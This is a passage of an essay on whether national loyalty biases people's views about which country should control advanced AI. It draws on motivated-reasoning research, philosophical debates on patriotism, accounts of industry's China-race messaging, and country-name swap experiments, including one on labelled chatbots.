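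The inflation might even have little to do with countries. People tend to overestimate small shares of almost anything, and *National narcissism and proportion estimation in surveys* raises the possibility that this explains the high figures. The results of a similar study of American states fit this explanation as well as they fit pride. Participants gave very high figures for their own states even after researchers reminded them that there were 50 states and that the total had to be 100%, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Americans Exaggerate Their Home State's Role in Building the Nation*. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to ask the same people about other states or countries too. If Russians also gave Brazil 50%, for example, the inflation would come from how they estimate proportions rather than from pride.

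### How people find reasons for what they want to believe

Few people say that their country should control advanced AI simply because it is their country. They give other reasons, often good ones. The sceptics therefore need to explain how loyalty could produce those reasons, and they can draw on *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990). In it, the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people who want to reach a particular conclusion still try to be rational. They look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if they find one. But their wishes affect where they look and which rules of reasoning they apply. Because they don't notice this, they have what other psychologists had called an "illusion of objectivity".

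People first search selectively for evidence. An American who wonders whether her government could be trusted with advanced AI may think of Watergate, when the press and the courts helped to bring down a president, but not of the mass surveillance programmes that the government kept secret for years until Edward Snowden exposed them. A man in Beijing who wonders the same about his own government may think of the Communist Party's success in reducing poverty before he thinks of the Great Leap Forward. Each of them knows about both kinds of event and could probably argue the opposite case at another time.

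The evidence for this step is weaker than for the others. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed the research and found that people remember welcome information better, but only slightly and inconsistently. Sometimes they remember unwelcome facts particularly well because they want to rebut them. People are also generally selective about what they choose to read, though this varies a lot between studies.

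The second step, and the one with the strongest support, is to test unwelcome evidence more strictly. In a 1979 experiment that Kunda describes, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two studies, one concluding that it deterred crime and the other that it didn't. Both groups found more fault with the study they disagreed with. They complained about small samples or missing controls, which are respectable objections, but whether they raised them depended on the study's conclusion.

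Those people may have found one result less plausible, so Kunda tested a case in which only some readers had a reason to dislike the conclusion. She gave men and women an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of it were less convinced than women who drank little. This difference did not appear among men, who presumably had the same prior beliefs about caffeine, or among women when the article described the risks as mild.

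An American who accepts a US government test of a Chinese model at once, but would have questioned a Chinese agency's test of an American model, is applying scrutiny selectively. It is sensible to ask who ran a test, whether or not the result is welcome.

The third step is to choose the criteria after seeing whom they favour. Kunda describes an experiment in which people estimated how likely it was that a car was green. They usually ignored how common green cars were, but when they had to answer as the lawyer for the green car company, they used that figure and gave much lower estimates when green cars were rare. Kunda notes that the role may simply have made them think harder, but either way, people started using a sound rule they had overlooked once it was useful to them.

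People arguing about which country should lead in AI can change their criterion when another country meets it. Someone says that the United States should lead because its voters can remove their leaders. When a listener replies that India's voters can too, the speaker says that American labs are the most competent. If Chinese labs then draw level, the speaker goes back to elections. A supporter of China might cite the government's competence at long-term planning, then switch to the size of China's population when someone suggests Singapore. Neither speaker is necessarily arguing in bad faith, because a leading country might need both qualities. But someone who believes that should be able to say so before hearing which countries qualify, and should be willing to accept any country that does.

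People can also judge two countries by the same criterion but compare each with something different. Hutmacher and colleagues give the example of judging a disliked politician by how politicians should behave, and a favourite by how other politicians actually behave. Similarly, an American can condemn Chinese surveillance by the standards of a free society and excuse American surveillance on the grounds that China's is worse. That may be true, and a Chinese official can do the same with American military interventions.

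People can also apply double standards when they judge motives. Wright (2021), in *Tribalism Among Nations*, draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis to argue that nations often see a rival's defensive measures as offensive. An American might regard military AI as deterrence when the Pentagon buys it and as preparation for war when China's army does. But suspicion of another country's weapons isn't always a sign of bias. Jervis also emphasised that two countries can end up in an arms race even if both judge each other's intentions correctly, because a peaceful government may change its mind or lose power.

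Kunda thought that people could believe what they wanted only as far as they could justify it. In a later experiment, people who read a study about caffeine and disliked its conclusion rated its methods as less sound, but they could still tell its stronger features from its weaker ones. Hutmacher and colleagues add that motivated reasoning seems most common where the evidence is ambiguous. This may be why Chinese writers concede that American labs are ahead, which is fairly easy to check, but not that an American lead would be better for the world. It also means that motivated people often have real evidence. An American who badly wants to believe that the Chinese Communist Party would misuse advanced AI can point to its repression in Xinjiang.

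The most serious objection to these explanations is that an observer usually can't distinguish wanting something to be true from already expecting it to be true. Someone who has read about Chinese censorship for years has good reason to distrust a reassuring report from a Chinese ministry, whatever their own nationality. One experiment in Hutmacher and colleagues' review tried to separate the two. Participants said whether they thought a policy worked and, separately, whether they supported it. They then rated the methods of an invented study, some knowing its results and some not. Both their expectations and their wishes biased the ratings. So patriotism probably affects how people weigh evidence about AI, but an observer who sees an American reject a Chinese report can't tell how much of the rejection comes from patriotism.

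### Seeing bias in other people

Knowing about such biases may not lead people to correct for them. Three studies in *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002) suggest that people mostly apply the knowledge to others. In the first survey, 24 Stanford students read descriptions of eight biases and rated from 1 to 9 how strongly each affected them and the average American. Their mean ratings were 5.31 for themselves and 6.75 for the average American. Stanford students may well reason better than average, so the researchers asked another class to compare themselves with their own classmates. These students rated themselves 5.05 and their classmates 5.85, a smaller gap.

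The students did not claim to be less prone than their classmates to procrastination or fear of public speaking, perhaps because people notice when they are putting something off. They are much less likely to notice that they have asked too few questions about a report whose findings they welcome, because the report just seems convincing to them.

In another study, 91 students compared themselves with other Stanford students on traits such as objectivity and selfishness, and 87% rated themselves better than average. The researchers then told them that most people overrate themselves and asked how accurate their own ratings had been. Of those who had rated themselves above average, 63% said their ratings were accurate, 13% said they had been too modest, and only 24% admitted to bias. Some of the other 76% were no doubt right, since plenty of people are better than average, but it's unlikely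 that nearly all of them were.

Pronin and colleagues also suggest that people may admit that their background shaped their views but believe that in their own case it gave them insight. Such claims of insight are common in arguments about AI and hard to dismiss. A Uyghur exile knows things about the Chinese state that most Americans don't, and an Iraqi who lived through the invasion of 2003 knows things about American power. Each could reasonably claim insight and suspect the other of bias.

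The blind spot also affects people who attribute everyone else's preferences to nationalism. They are as likely as anyone to overlook their own motives for thinking so, such as a dislike of their government or the pleasure of seeming impartial.

### Who gains from the race story

Kunda's account covers any wish about the outcome, including a wish for money. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) traces how American technology companies have used the idea of a race with China since about 2017. That year Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook was courting the Chinese government in 2016. Two years later, testifying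 to the Senate after a privacy scandal, he warned that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

Companies have since used the argument for many purposes. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". Palantir and Scale AI used the argument to push for more military spending on AI, and both won large Pentagon contracts. A website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz said that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission on the Trump administration's AI plan and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright restrictions on training data.

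Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, has described the same effect in his own conversations with policymakers. According to Responsible Statecraft, he said that those who favour regulating AI change their position when he brings up China, and start to talk about helping American companies beat the Chinese. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* likewise describes the race as an argument that industry has used mainly against regulation since the mid-2010s.

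The disagreement over chips is probably the sceptics' best example. Nvidia calls the export controls that Anthropic wants to tighten "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Both companies start from the goal of an American lead, and each arrives at a policy that suits its business. They can't both be right about the controls, but they could both be right that an American lead would be good, and both may be sincere.

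Much of the money now goes into elections. In August 2025, Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on campaigns), which raised over $100 million. One of its stated aims was to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video ad campaigns before the 2026 midterms. One ad praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting back against Trump's movement, and another praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that by late October the AI super PACs had begun to change tactics because of a backlash from voters in both parties. Groups that choose their messages to suit voters may believe what they say about China, but their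 ads are poor evidence that they do.

Critics of the race story have interests too. *From dark money campaigns to official narratives* (2026), published by the state-run People's Daily Online, drew on a WIRED report about Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to Leading the Future that was stoking fears about China. The Communist Party, which owns People's Daily, would like readers to think that companies manufactured those fears. In the other direction, the head of the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, said that American lawmakers who called for more regulation were "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign. Transformer discloses that its own main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links with Anthropic and funded some of the think tanks that shaped the Biden administration's export controls. The WIRED report doesn't become false because a Chinese state outlet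 repeats it, and the same standard has to apply to claims by Anthropic and OpenAI that serve their interests.

Transformer accepts that some of those who warn about China are sincere, and people's financial interests can also result from their beliefs. Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after publishing *Situational Awareness*. The fund invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, and now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. He profits if people act on his argument. But someone who sincerely expected AI to transform the world within a few years would make the same investments, so the fund isn't evidence of whether he is sincere or right.

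Evidence about China is more useful for judging the race story than evidence about who tells it. China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy doesn't mention AGI, and Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a serious state-led attempt to build AGI would need. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers and the industry as a whole were more focused on several other races, such as making models more efficient. This undermines the claim that both governments are racing to build AGI. It doesn't show that China isn't competing, since Chinese officials say it is and its latest five-year plan mentions exploring paths to general AI.

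How much a belief's origin should count against it is a separate question, but at least one warning from an interested party has held up well. In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper ad that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War". His company sold AI services to the Pentagon, and the accompanying letter warned that China's AI capabilities were growing rapidly. DeepSeek had released its R1 model the day before the ad ran, and Chinese labs have since stayed within months of American ones. Wang was right about China's progress, but it doesn't follow that America had to win or that the government should adopt the five-point plan in his letter.

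## The case that favouring one's own country is legitimate

Some people could accept most of what the sceptics say about loyalty and still want their own country to control advanced AI, because they think loyalty is a good reason to want it. In the online magazine Cato Unbound (2008), the political theorist William Galston compared this kind of loyalty to a parent's. He wrote that he cherishes his son above other children because the young man is his own, and that this would be wrong only if it made him indifferent to other children, for example if he voted against local property taxes once his son was too old for school.

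### Loyalty as part of morality

The modern debate about patriotism largely began with Alasdair MacIntyre's lecture *Is Patriotism a Virtue?* (1984), which distinguished patriotism from support for a country because of the ideal it champions. During the First World War, Max Weber backed Germany in the name of *Kultur* and Émile Durkheim backed France in the name of civilisation. Reasons like these, if they are good, apply to people of every nationality. A patriot, by contrast, values her country's achievements partly because they are her country's. By this definition, many public arguments for an American lead in AI aren't patriotic. Anthropic's claim that democracies should lead, for instance, would give Brazilians as much reason to agree as it gives Americans.

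Many philosophers hold that to judge morally is to judge impersonally, counting everyone equally wherever they were born. Patriotism then looks like a vice, because it lets an accident of birth decide whose interests come first. MacIntyre describes a rival view in which patriotism is a central virtue. On this view, people learn moral rules in the form their own community gives them. Societies may all tell children to honour their parents, for example, but disagree about what that involves. The rules are worth following because they sustain a way of life, which people can enjoy only in a particular place with particular people. Being moral is also hard, and most people manage it only because those around them expect it. If this is true, nobody can simply set loyalty to the community against morality, because the community is what makes its members moral.

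MacIntyre doesn't claim to have shown that those premises are true. Even if they are, they may not support loyalty to a country. Stephen Nathanson objected in 1989 that people might owe their moral understanding to a family, a town or a religion instead, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Patriotism* (2009). A Californian who learned right from wrong from her parents and her church may owe little to the federal government, which would control the AI.

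MacIntyre's patriot doesn't have to support the government, because her loyalty is to the nation as a project that began before she was born and will continue after her. MacIntyre's example is Adam von Trott, a German patriot whom the Nazis executed after the 1944 attempt on Hitler's life. An American patriot could therefore oppose giving advanced AI to a particular president, and a Chinese patriot could oppose giving it to the Communist Party.

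The hardest cases for this view are conflicts over something that two communities both need and can't share, such as land or fuel. Impersonal morality requires allocating it with equal regard for everyone, while patriotism requires each side to press its own claim, sometimes by going to war. Advanced AI would create this kind of conflict if the first country to get it gained a decisive advantage over the rest. MacIntyre admits that patriotism can require people to work for a national success that is bad for humanity, and that this makes it a permanent source of moral danger. He thinks impersonal morality is dangerous too, because a country can't defend itself if its soldiers will fight only when they personally judge its cause to be right.

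### Special concern within limits

Most philosophers who defend patriotism favour a milder kind. Nathanson calls his version moderate patriotism. A moderate patriot feels special affection and concern for her country and will make sacrifices for it, but only within the limits that morality sets for everyone. She will fight for it only in a just war. She also cares about foreigners and sometimes puts their needs first. If her country falls below certain standards, she withdraws her support.

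Marcia Baron, another philosopher, explains how such partiality can be consistent with impartial morality. People can ask impartially how much partiality it would be good for everyone to show, and then be partial to that extent in daily life. Within limits, she argues, it is good for an American to put American interests first, and so equally good for a Cuban to put Cuban interests first.

Suppose a nurse in Ohio wants the United States to hold the most capable AI. She can vote against the president, sue a federal agency and complain to her representative in Congress. If another country held the technology and harmed her with it, she would have none of these options against its government. A nurse in Kerala can vote against India's government but has no say in the US government, so she has the same reason to want India to hold the technology. Their wishes are incompatible, but neither nurse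 is mistaken, and each can see that the other's wish is as reasonable as her own.

A Chinese nurse has a weaker version of this reason, since she can't vote her leaders out. She might still expect Beijing to worry more than Washington would about unrest in her city, and to spend more of the gains from AI on her hospital. The reason depends on how far a government actually answers to its citizens, which could change. If AI allowed an American president to govern without the cooperation of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, the nurse in Ohio would lose much of her reason for wanting him to control it.

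The nurse's argument also avoids an objection that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises against treating patriotism as morally valuable. The objection is that if favouring a country were valuable just because it is "my" country, racism would be valuable for the same reason. The nurse can reply that her preference rests on her vote and her right to sue. MacIntyre would probably say that this is self-interest and has little to do with patriotism. She may accept that, since her argument only needs the preference to be legitimate.

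But her reason supports only the claim that American control would be better for Americans. If she tells the nurse in Kerala that it would be better for everyone, she needs evidence about how the United States would treat people who can't vote there, and her loyalty isn't evidence of that. She also can't call her preference patriotism and the Indian nurse's nationalism when both have the same basis, though people often do.

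### Whether patriots can see their country clearly

This assumes that the nurse can keep what she values separate from what she believes. The philosopher Simon Keller doubts that patriots can. In "Patriotism as Bad Faith" (2005) he compares loyalty to a country with loyalty to a parent. A man can love his father without thinking him better than other men, or even particularly good. A patriot, however, has to think that her country deserves her loyalty, so she points to qualities such as its freedom or its achievements. Yet these qualities aren't what made her loyal. She wouldn't transfer her loyalty to a neighbouring country if she learned that it had more of them.

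On Keller's account, a patriot needs to believe in her country's merits whether or not the evidence supports them. If she knew she held this belief out of loyalty, it would no longer justify the loyalty, so she hides its source from herself, which Keller calls bad faith. In an interview with Sardoč, *The trouble with patriotism* (2023), Keller adds that countries are too big and varied to have the single, admirable character that patriots imagine.

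In *Patriotism Without Bad Faith*, Callan (2011) gives the example of young American infantrymen in the Second World War. Many believed that their country's tanks were the best in the world, though German tanks seriously outgunned them. The few who noticed found this demoralising and had to explain it away in front of the others.

If Keller is right, people who start by wanting their country to lead will tend to come to believe that its lead would be good for everyone, and will think the evidence persuaded them. Ziva Kunda describes how this could happen in her work on motivated reasoning. Keller adds that we should expect it of patriots in particular, because their loyalty seems to them to depend on that belief being true.

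A patriot can avoid the charge of bad faith by making no claims about her country's merits and saying that it is her home and she needs no further reason to favour it. Keller may have conceded in later work that such a person escapes bad faith. But most people who argue that their country should lead in AI also praise its institutions or its generosity.

Callan thinks patriotism can rest on hope instead of flattering beliefs about one's country. He discusses Zarah Ghahramani, an Iranian student whom the authorities tortured in Tehran's Evin prison, and who consoled herself with the thought that she would still have Iran. She plainly had no illusions about the state. He argues that her love of Iran is justified by the worth of the lives of more than 70 million people and a reasonable hope that they can build just institutions. She doesn't need to think that Iran is better than anywhere else.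 Similarly, a Chinese patriot could want China to flourish without wanting the Communist Party to control advanced AI.

Costa (2011), in *The Fragility of Patriotism*, doubts that the people can be separated so easily from the state, because many unjust governments have the active support of much of the population. She also points out that hope can itself be a way of refusing to face facts. She thinks the American poet Anthony Hecht is a better counterexample to Keller. As an infantryman in the same war, Hecht watched two of his company's machine guns kill a group of German women and children who were carrying white flags. The other men spent the day making excuses, but Hecht lost all his patriotism. He had apparently been a sincere patriot, yet he changed his mind when he saw the evidence.

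Costa also thinks Keller's critics and supporters need a stricter definition of bad faith. People, including scientists, generally interpret surprising evidence in light of what they already believe. This becomes bad faith only when someone does it so persistently that almost nothing could change their mind. She concludes that honest patriotism is possible but fragile, since a patriot who keeps looking at the facts may find she can no longer be one.

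Keller seems to have identified a strong tendency among patriots, but not one that every patriot must have. The nurse in Ohio could test herself by writing down what would persuade her that American control of advanced AI would be bad for people elsewhere. If she can't think of anything, Keller's diagnosis probably fits her.

### Giving friends, and countries, the benefit of the doubt

A bolder defence is that some bias in belief is part of loyalty and can be good. The philosopher Sarah Stroud argued in 2006 that friendship may involve this kind of bias, and Keller reached a similar view independently. As *Friendship and Epistemic Norms* (2013) describes their position, good friends hesitate to believe discreditable claims about each other and look for charitable interpretations that they wouldn't look for on a stranger's behalf. Someone who hears that a friend has stolen from his employer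 and weighs the evidence just as a juror would may seem a poor friend. Perhaps a citizen who hears that her government has misused AI owes it a similar effort.

Philosophers disagree about whether the argument works even for friends. Crawford (2019) argues in *Believing the best* that being a good friend partly involves having attitudes that respond to what one's friends are actually like, so friendship can't supply reasons for biased beliefs. People can also be loyal without believing anything unwarranted. For example, someone can find a lawyer for a friend and visit him in prison while thinking he is guilty.

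The argument is much weaker for countries. A charitable view of a friend often rests on years of evidence that strangers lack, but nobody meets more than a tiny fraction of their compatriots. Trust based on group membership can also turn into prejudice. *Partiality and prejudice in trusting* (Hawley, 2014) moves from trust between friends to questions about trust based on race or gender, and nationality raises similar questions. People in the 42-nation experiment were right to expect more from compatriots, but how compatriots treat one another is weak evidence of how a state would treat foreigners.

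Misplaced trust in a government also harms different people than misplaced trust in a friend. If someone thinks too well of a friend, the two of them usually bear much of the harm. If Americans or Chinese think too well of their own government's plans for advanced AI, many of the people harmed will live in other countries. Others may be fellow citizens, and it is hard to see why loyalty to one's country should mean believing its officials over the citizens they have harmed.

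### What people mean by patriotism

A politician who appeals to patriotism has to use the word as the public understands it, however philosophers define moderate patriotism. *What is a Patriot?* (Yeung, Quek and Wang, 2024) reports parallel national surveys of how people in China and the United States understand the word. Scholars usually distinguish benign patriotism from malign nationalism, but most Chinese respondents and about a third of Americans understood patriotism as nationalism. These respondents also had more hawkish views on foreign policy. The surveys can't show that the definition caused the views, since hawkish people may prefer a more aggressive idea of what patriotism requires.

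Earlier research seems to contradict this. In three surveys in China and the United States in 2009, Gries, Zhang and colleagues found that patriotism and nationalism were highly distinct in China but similar in the United States. Chinese patriotism went with a benign internationalism and did not affect how threatening people thought the United States was, but nationalism did. Both results can be right, because Gries and colleagues compared attitudes while Yeung and colleagues asked what a word means. A Chinese respondent could love his country without wishing to dominate others and still think "patriotic" means something more aggressive. Public opinion may also have changed between the surveys.

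Another pair of surveys by Quek, with Jiaqian Ni and Mengqiao Wang, found that Americans' national pride comes largely from ideas, while Chinese people's comes largely from material things. This may make it easier for Americans to slide from claims about what is good for their country to claims about what is good for everyone. Someone who is proud of her country's liberty can believe that its power is good for everyone more readily than someone who is proud of its railways, because she thinks everyone should have liberty.

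### A technology that affects everyone

Cosmopolitans hold that people's primary allegiance is to humanity as a whole. Leo Tolstoy thought this left no room for patriotism, but many cosmopolitans accept strong loyalties to compatriots, as Boston Review's *Patriotism for Cosmopolitans* explains. They can still object to partiality about advanced AI in particular, just as someone can accept that a judge loves her son more than other people's children and still object to her presiding at his trial. One common justification for favouring compatriots is that it divides up the work of helping people. Norway and Ghana, for example, each look after their own people better than the other could. That justification fails if one country controls a technology that shapes life everywhere, because other governments can no longer protect their own people from that country's decisions.

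The patriot can answer that there is no impartial world government to control advanced AI. Galston argues that democratic politics can happen only within separate political communities. In *In Defense of a Reasonable Patriotism* (Cato Unbound, 2008), he notes that even George Kateb, a severe critic of patriotism, accepts that people need governments for their security and shouldn't act as though a global community already existed. On this view, some state or company will control advanced AI whatever cosmopolitans prefer, and a democratic state would at least be accountable to its own citizens.

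This is a reasonable defence of control by states, and by democracies rather than dictatorships, but it doesn't favour the patriot's own country over any other democracy. The nurse in Kerala could make the same argument for India. The lack of a world government also doesn't mean that one country has to be in charge, since states can inspect one another and sign treaties that limit what each may do.

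Stephen Macedo's *Just Patriotism* (2011) defends patriotism as a dangerous virtue that needs safeguards at home, including stronger protection for dissent and a school curriculum that politicians can't manipulate. These would help citizens notice when their own government was misusing AI. People abroad would also need protections, such as a say in the rules and a way to challenge decisions that harm them. A moderate patriot in Ohio should be willing to offer a nurse in Kerala whatever protections the patriot would demand if India led in AI.

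## Whether judgments change when only the country's name changes

A patriot can put her own country's interests first and still judge the same conduct by the same standard wherever it happens. A swap experiment tests whether people do this. Researchers write two descriptions of an action, a proposal or a product that differ only in the country they name. They randomly assign each reader one version, so the two groups should be alike on average in their politics, knowledge and temperament. If the groups give clearly different verdicts, the country's name caused the difference.

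Suppose 60% of people who read that the United States uses AI to screen travellers' messages approve, compared with 35% of people who read the same about China. Changing the country's name then changes approval by 25 percentage points. Each person reads about only one country and may think their answer is fair, so the test doesn't rely on people noticing their own bias, which they are bad at. The test shows that the two countries are treated unequally, but not why the name matters or whether either group is wrong about the screening.

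### Double standards in the Cold War

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stuart Oskamp asked American university students about similar or identical actions by the United States and the Soviet Union. He reported in 1965 that the students applied a double standard. In a follow-up study, *A factor-analytic study of the double standard in attitudes* (1968), Oskamp and Hartry asked 320 first-year students about 50 actions that both countries had recently taken, then used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find which answers tended to rise and fall together.

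For both countries, the students' opinions of warlike or hostile actions were correlated. The three smaller groupings of opinions had little in common between the two countries. This suggests that the students weren't just rating every Soviet action lower by a fixed amount. Unless an action was openly hostile, its meaning to the students seems to have depended on which country took it. For example, they might have seen a loan to a poor country as generous if it came from the United States, but as an attempt to recruit an ally if it came from the Soviet Union.

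*U.S. and Canadian Attitudes Toward International Interactions* (1992) replicated Oskamp's work with American and French-Canadian students. The two groups answered parallel questionnaires, which combined Oskamp's statements that still applied with some new ones. Both groups had a double standard, but the Americans' was stronger. Gender, education and political party made little difference.

The French Canadians shared part of the double standard, so being American can't explain that part. They may have felt some loyalty to an ally, or known things about the Soviet government that made them trust it less. The extra part among Americans looks more like national loyalty, although American students had also grown up with different news and schoolbooks.

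Actions that sound identical when described can also differ in context. The United States put nuclear missiles in Turkey, near the Soviet border, and the Soviet Union put them in Cuba, near the American one. A student who excused the first and condemned the second might have been biased, or might have thought one government was more likely to start a war. Both explanations predict the same answers, and the newer experiments have this problem too.

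### A research proposal with German or Chinese partners

The largest recent experiment to swap country names concerns science funding, not control of AI, but its respondents were the kind of people who advise on both. In *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration*, Furnas, Jia and colleagues (2026) described an imaginary proposal to the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of basic research. American scientists would work with partners in either Germany or China on batteries, biotechnology, robotics or environmental science. The researchers randomly assigned both the country and the field. They told respondents that the work was unclassified and not subject to export controls. Respondents could support funding the proposal if it passed peer review, support funding it only with further conditions, or oppose it.

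The first sample had 1,249 members of the US foreign policy community: 254 current or former officials, 227 people at think tanks and 768 academics who study international relations. The second had 7,154 active scientists based in the United States.

| Respondents | Partners' country | Fund after peer review | Fund with further conditions | Don't fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy community | Germany | 68.2% | 29.6% | 2.3% |
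| Policy community | China | 27.6% | 59.8% | 12.6% |
| Scientists | Germany | 47.5% | 50.9% | 1.9% |
| Scientists | China | 29.7% | 65.8% | 4.5% |

Changing the partners' country to China lowered unconditional support for the proposal by about 41 percentage points in the policy community and 18 among scientists. About three quarters of the lost support in the policy community, and more than four fifths among scientists, shifted to conditional approval rather than rejection. Still, members of the policy community were between five and six times as likely to oppose funding when the partners were Chinese.

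The conditions scientists set suggest what worried them. Of the scientists who considered Chinese partners, 53% wanted an assurance that the partners had no ties to the military or security services, and 49% wanted the research to have no potential use in surveillance. About 35% set such conditions for German partners. These are reasonable concerns about a country where the Communist Party can direct companies and universities, and some American universities advise their researchers to check for the same things.

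Scientists also more often required that work with Chinese partners serve a global good, such as curing cancer. Furnas and colleagues take this as a sign that scientists sometimes hold Chinese proposals to a higher standard, since a security rule wouldn't require a global benefit. More charitably, someone who sees a greater risk in a project can sensibly ask for a greater benefit. But a reviewer who reasons this way should ask the same of a risky project with German partners.

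In the policy community, the penalty appeared in all four fields. The gap was slightly smaller in environmental science, where 76% gave unconditional support to German partners and 39% to Chinese ones. Scientists who had worked with colleagues in China responded much like those who hadn't. The penalty was smaller among Asian scientists than among white ones, but still substantial. These results make ethnic prejudice or unfamiliarity a poor explanation for most of the penalty. They are weaker evidence on whether national loyalty explains it, since an Asian American scientist can be as loyal to the United States as anyone else.

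Among those who read about Chinese partners, 34% of the international relations academics gave unconditional support, compared with 16% of officials and 18% of people at think tanks. Officials may know more about Chinese espionage than professors. They may also have more to lose from approving a project that later goes wrong, or work with colleagues who treat China as an adversary. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

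The exact numbers warrant some caution. Only about 4.5% of the invited scientists completed the survey, and they tended to be older and more productive than the rest, although weighting the answers to correct for this changed little. The survey also began by mentioning concerns about foreign influence. Everyone read that introduction, so it can't by itself explain the gap between Germany and China, but it may have made people generally more cautious and could have brought China's reputation to mind.

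### A chatbot with an American or a Chinese label

People who are wary of a Chinese partner might also resist a Chinese chatbot. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, tested this on 403 American adults in April 2026. Each participant read an introduction to a new AI model, either the American "DiscoveryAI" or the Chinese "ZhengheAI", and then debated it for three rounds. Both were actually OpenAI's GPT-4o, instructed to argue against whatever the participant believed. The topic was either whether some government surveillance is necessary for national security or whether social media makes people stupid.

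The chatbot raised participants' average agreement with its side from 25 to 36 on a scale from 0 to 100. Labelling it "American" or "Chinese" made no detectable difference. The results were about 12 times as likely if the label had no effect on persuasion as if it had one. Participants also conceded points to the "Chinese" model about as often as to the "American" one, and only 10 of their 1,209 messages insulted the model or its origin. The researchers excluded anyone who couldn't recall the model's name and country afterwards, so the remaining participants had noticed the label.

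The label did affect trust before the conversation started. Participants thought the "Chinese" model was less likely to have integrity and to care about its users, but the difference was small (0.26 standard deviations). Their confidence that the model would work well was the same for both labels.

So the country's name changed what people thought of the model's intentions but not of its competence. Someone considering a chatbot's point about social media can judge the argument herself, so it doesn't matter much who built the chatbot. But when she decides which government should control a very powerful technology, she can't judge every future use in advance and has to rely on what she thinks the government intends. A modest effect on trust in intentions could therefore matter more in decisions about who controls advanced AI than it did in these debates.

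Liu and colleagues also measured collective narcissism, a belief in the greatness of one's nation combined with resentment that others don't recognise it. People who scored high on this changed their minds slightly less whichever label they saw, although the researchers had expected them to be especially resistant to the Chinese label. Their national pride seems to have accompanied a general reluctance to be persuaded, even by a chatbot they thought was American. This counts against the idea that strong national feeling makes people accept whatever their own side says.

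The experiment had too few participants to rule out small differences between the labels. For the change in people's stated opinions, it excluded differences of 0.28 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed an effect as large as the favouritism in the 42-nation study of giving, which was 0.22. An analysis of what participants wrote during the debates excluded differences of 0.20 or more.

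With only two labels, the trust result also can't show whether the American name raised trust or the Chinese name lowered it. *One Schema, Two Verdicts?* describes a better design, in which the same model carries one of three labels: the participants' own nation, a rival power or an international open-source community. If people rate their own nation's model above the community's, they are favouring their own side, and if they rate the rival's below it, they are penalising the rival. The community label isn't perfectly neutral, since "open-source" suggests that the model can be inspected, but it is much closer to neutral than either country's name. The study concludes that people judge AI partly by its geopolitical identity as well as by what it can do. In a separate experiment, messages presenting technology as a national threat made people feel less positive about a foreign AI system.

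### Chinese users and their reasons

Evidence from China is more limited, but it shows a similar split between intentions and competence. *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (Huang, Jia and Pan, 2026) surveyed 405 people in mainland China who had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI. On a five-point scale, respondents rated DeepSeek only slightly higher than ChatGPT for competence and reliability (3.58 against 3.50). DeepSeek's lead in emotional trust, such as willingness to share worries with the system, was about three times as large (3.44 against 3.18).

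This comparison changed more than the country's name, because DeepSeek and ChatGPT are different products. DeepSeek may handle Chinese idioms and manners better. ChatGPT is also hard to reach from mainland China without special software, which could make anyone less attached to it.

The preference depended on how much people trusted the Chinese government to handle AI. Among those with low trust, the two systems scored almost the same for competence, and DeepSeek led by only 0.09 points on emotional trust. Among those with high trust, DeepSeek led by 0.19 points on competence and 0.43 on emotional trust. If being Chinese were enough to produce the preference, the distrustful users should have had it too. Users' trust in their government seems to have mattered more, although a survey like this can't show whether the trust or the preference came first.

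Interviews show that such reasons are hard to sort. Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* reports that 17 of 20 regular AI users interviewed in Shanghai strongly preferred Chinese tools. A schoolteacher said that choosing one felt "like supporting our own team", which is plain loyalty. An office worker said that if a Chinese company leaked her data, she could at least seek protection as a citizen, but she wouldn't know whom to call if the data went to the United States. The nurse in Ohio wanted American control for nearly the same reason.

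A graduate student used DeepSeek for most things because she thought ChatGPT might pass her data to the US government. When she wanted to complain about her university, she used ChatGPT so the Chinese government wouldn't know. She had no fixed loyalty to either country's AI and chose based on which government could hurt her for what she was typing.

### Loyalty or prior belief

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that the usual experiments on political bias often can't show what researchers want them to show. When researchers replace "Germany" with "China" and keep every other word the same, readers may still judge the two versions differently because of what they already believe about each country. A reviewer who thinks that 2% of German partners and 20% of Chinese partners have hidden military ties will treat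 two proposals differently when only the partner's country changes, even if she has no feelings about either country, and so would a reviewer from Peru with the same beliefs.

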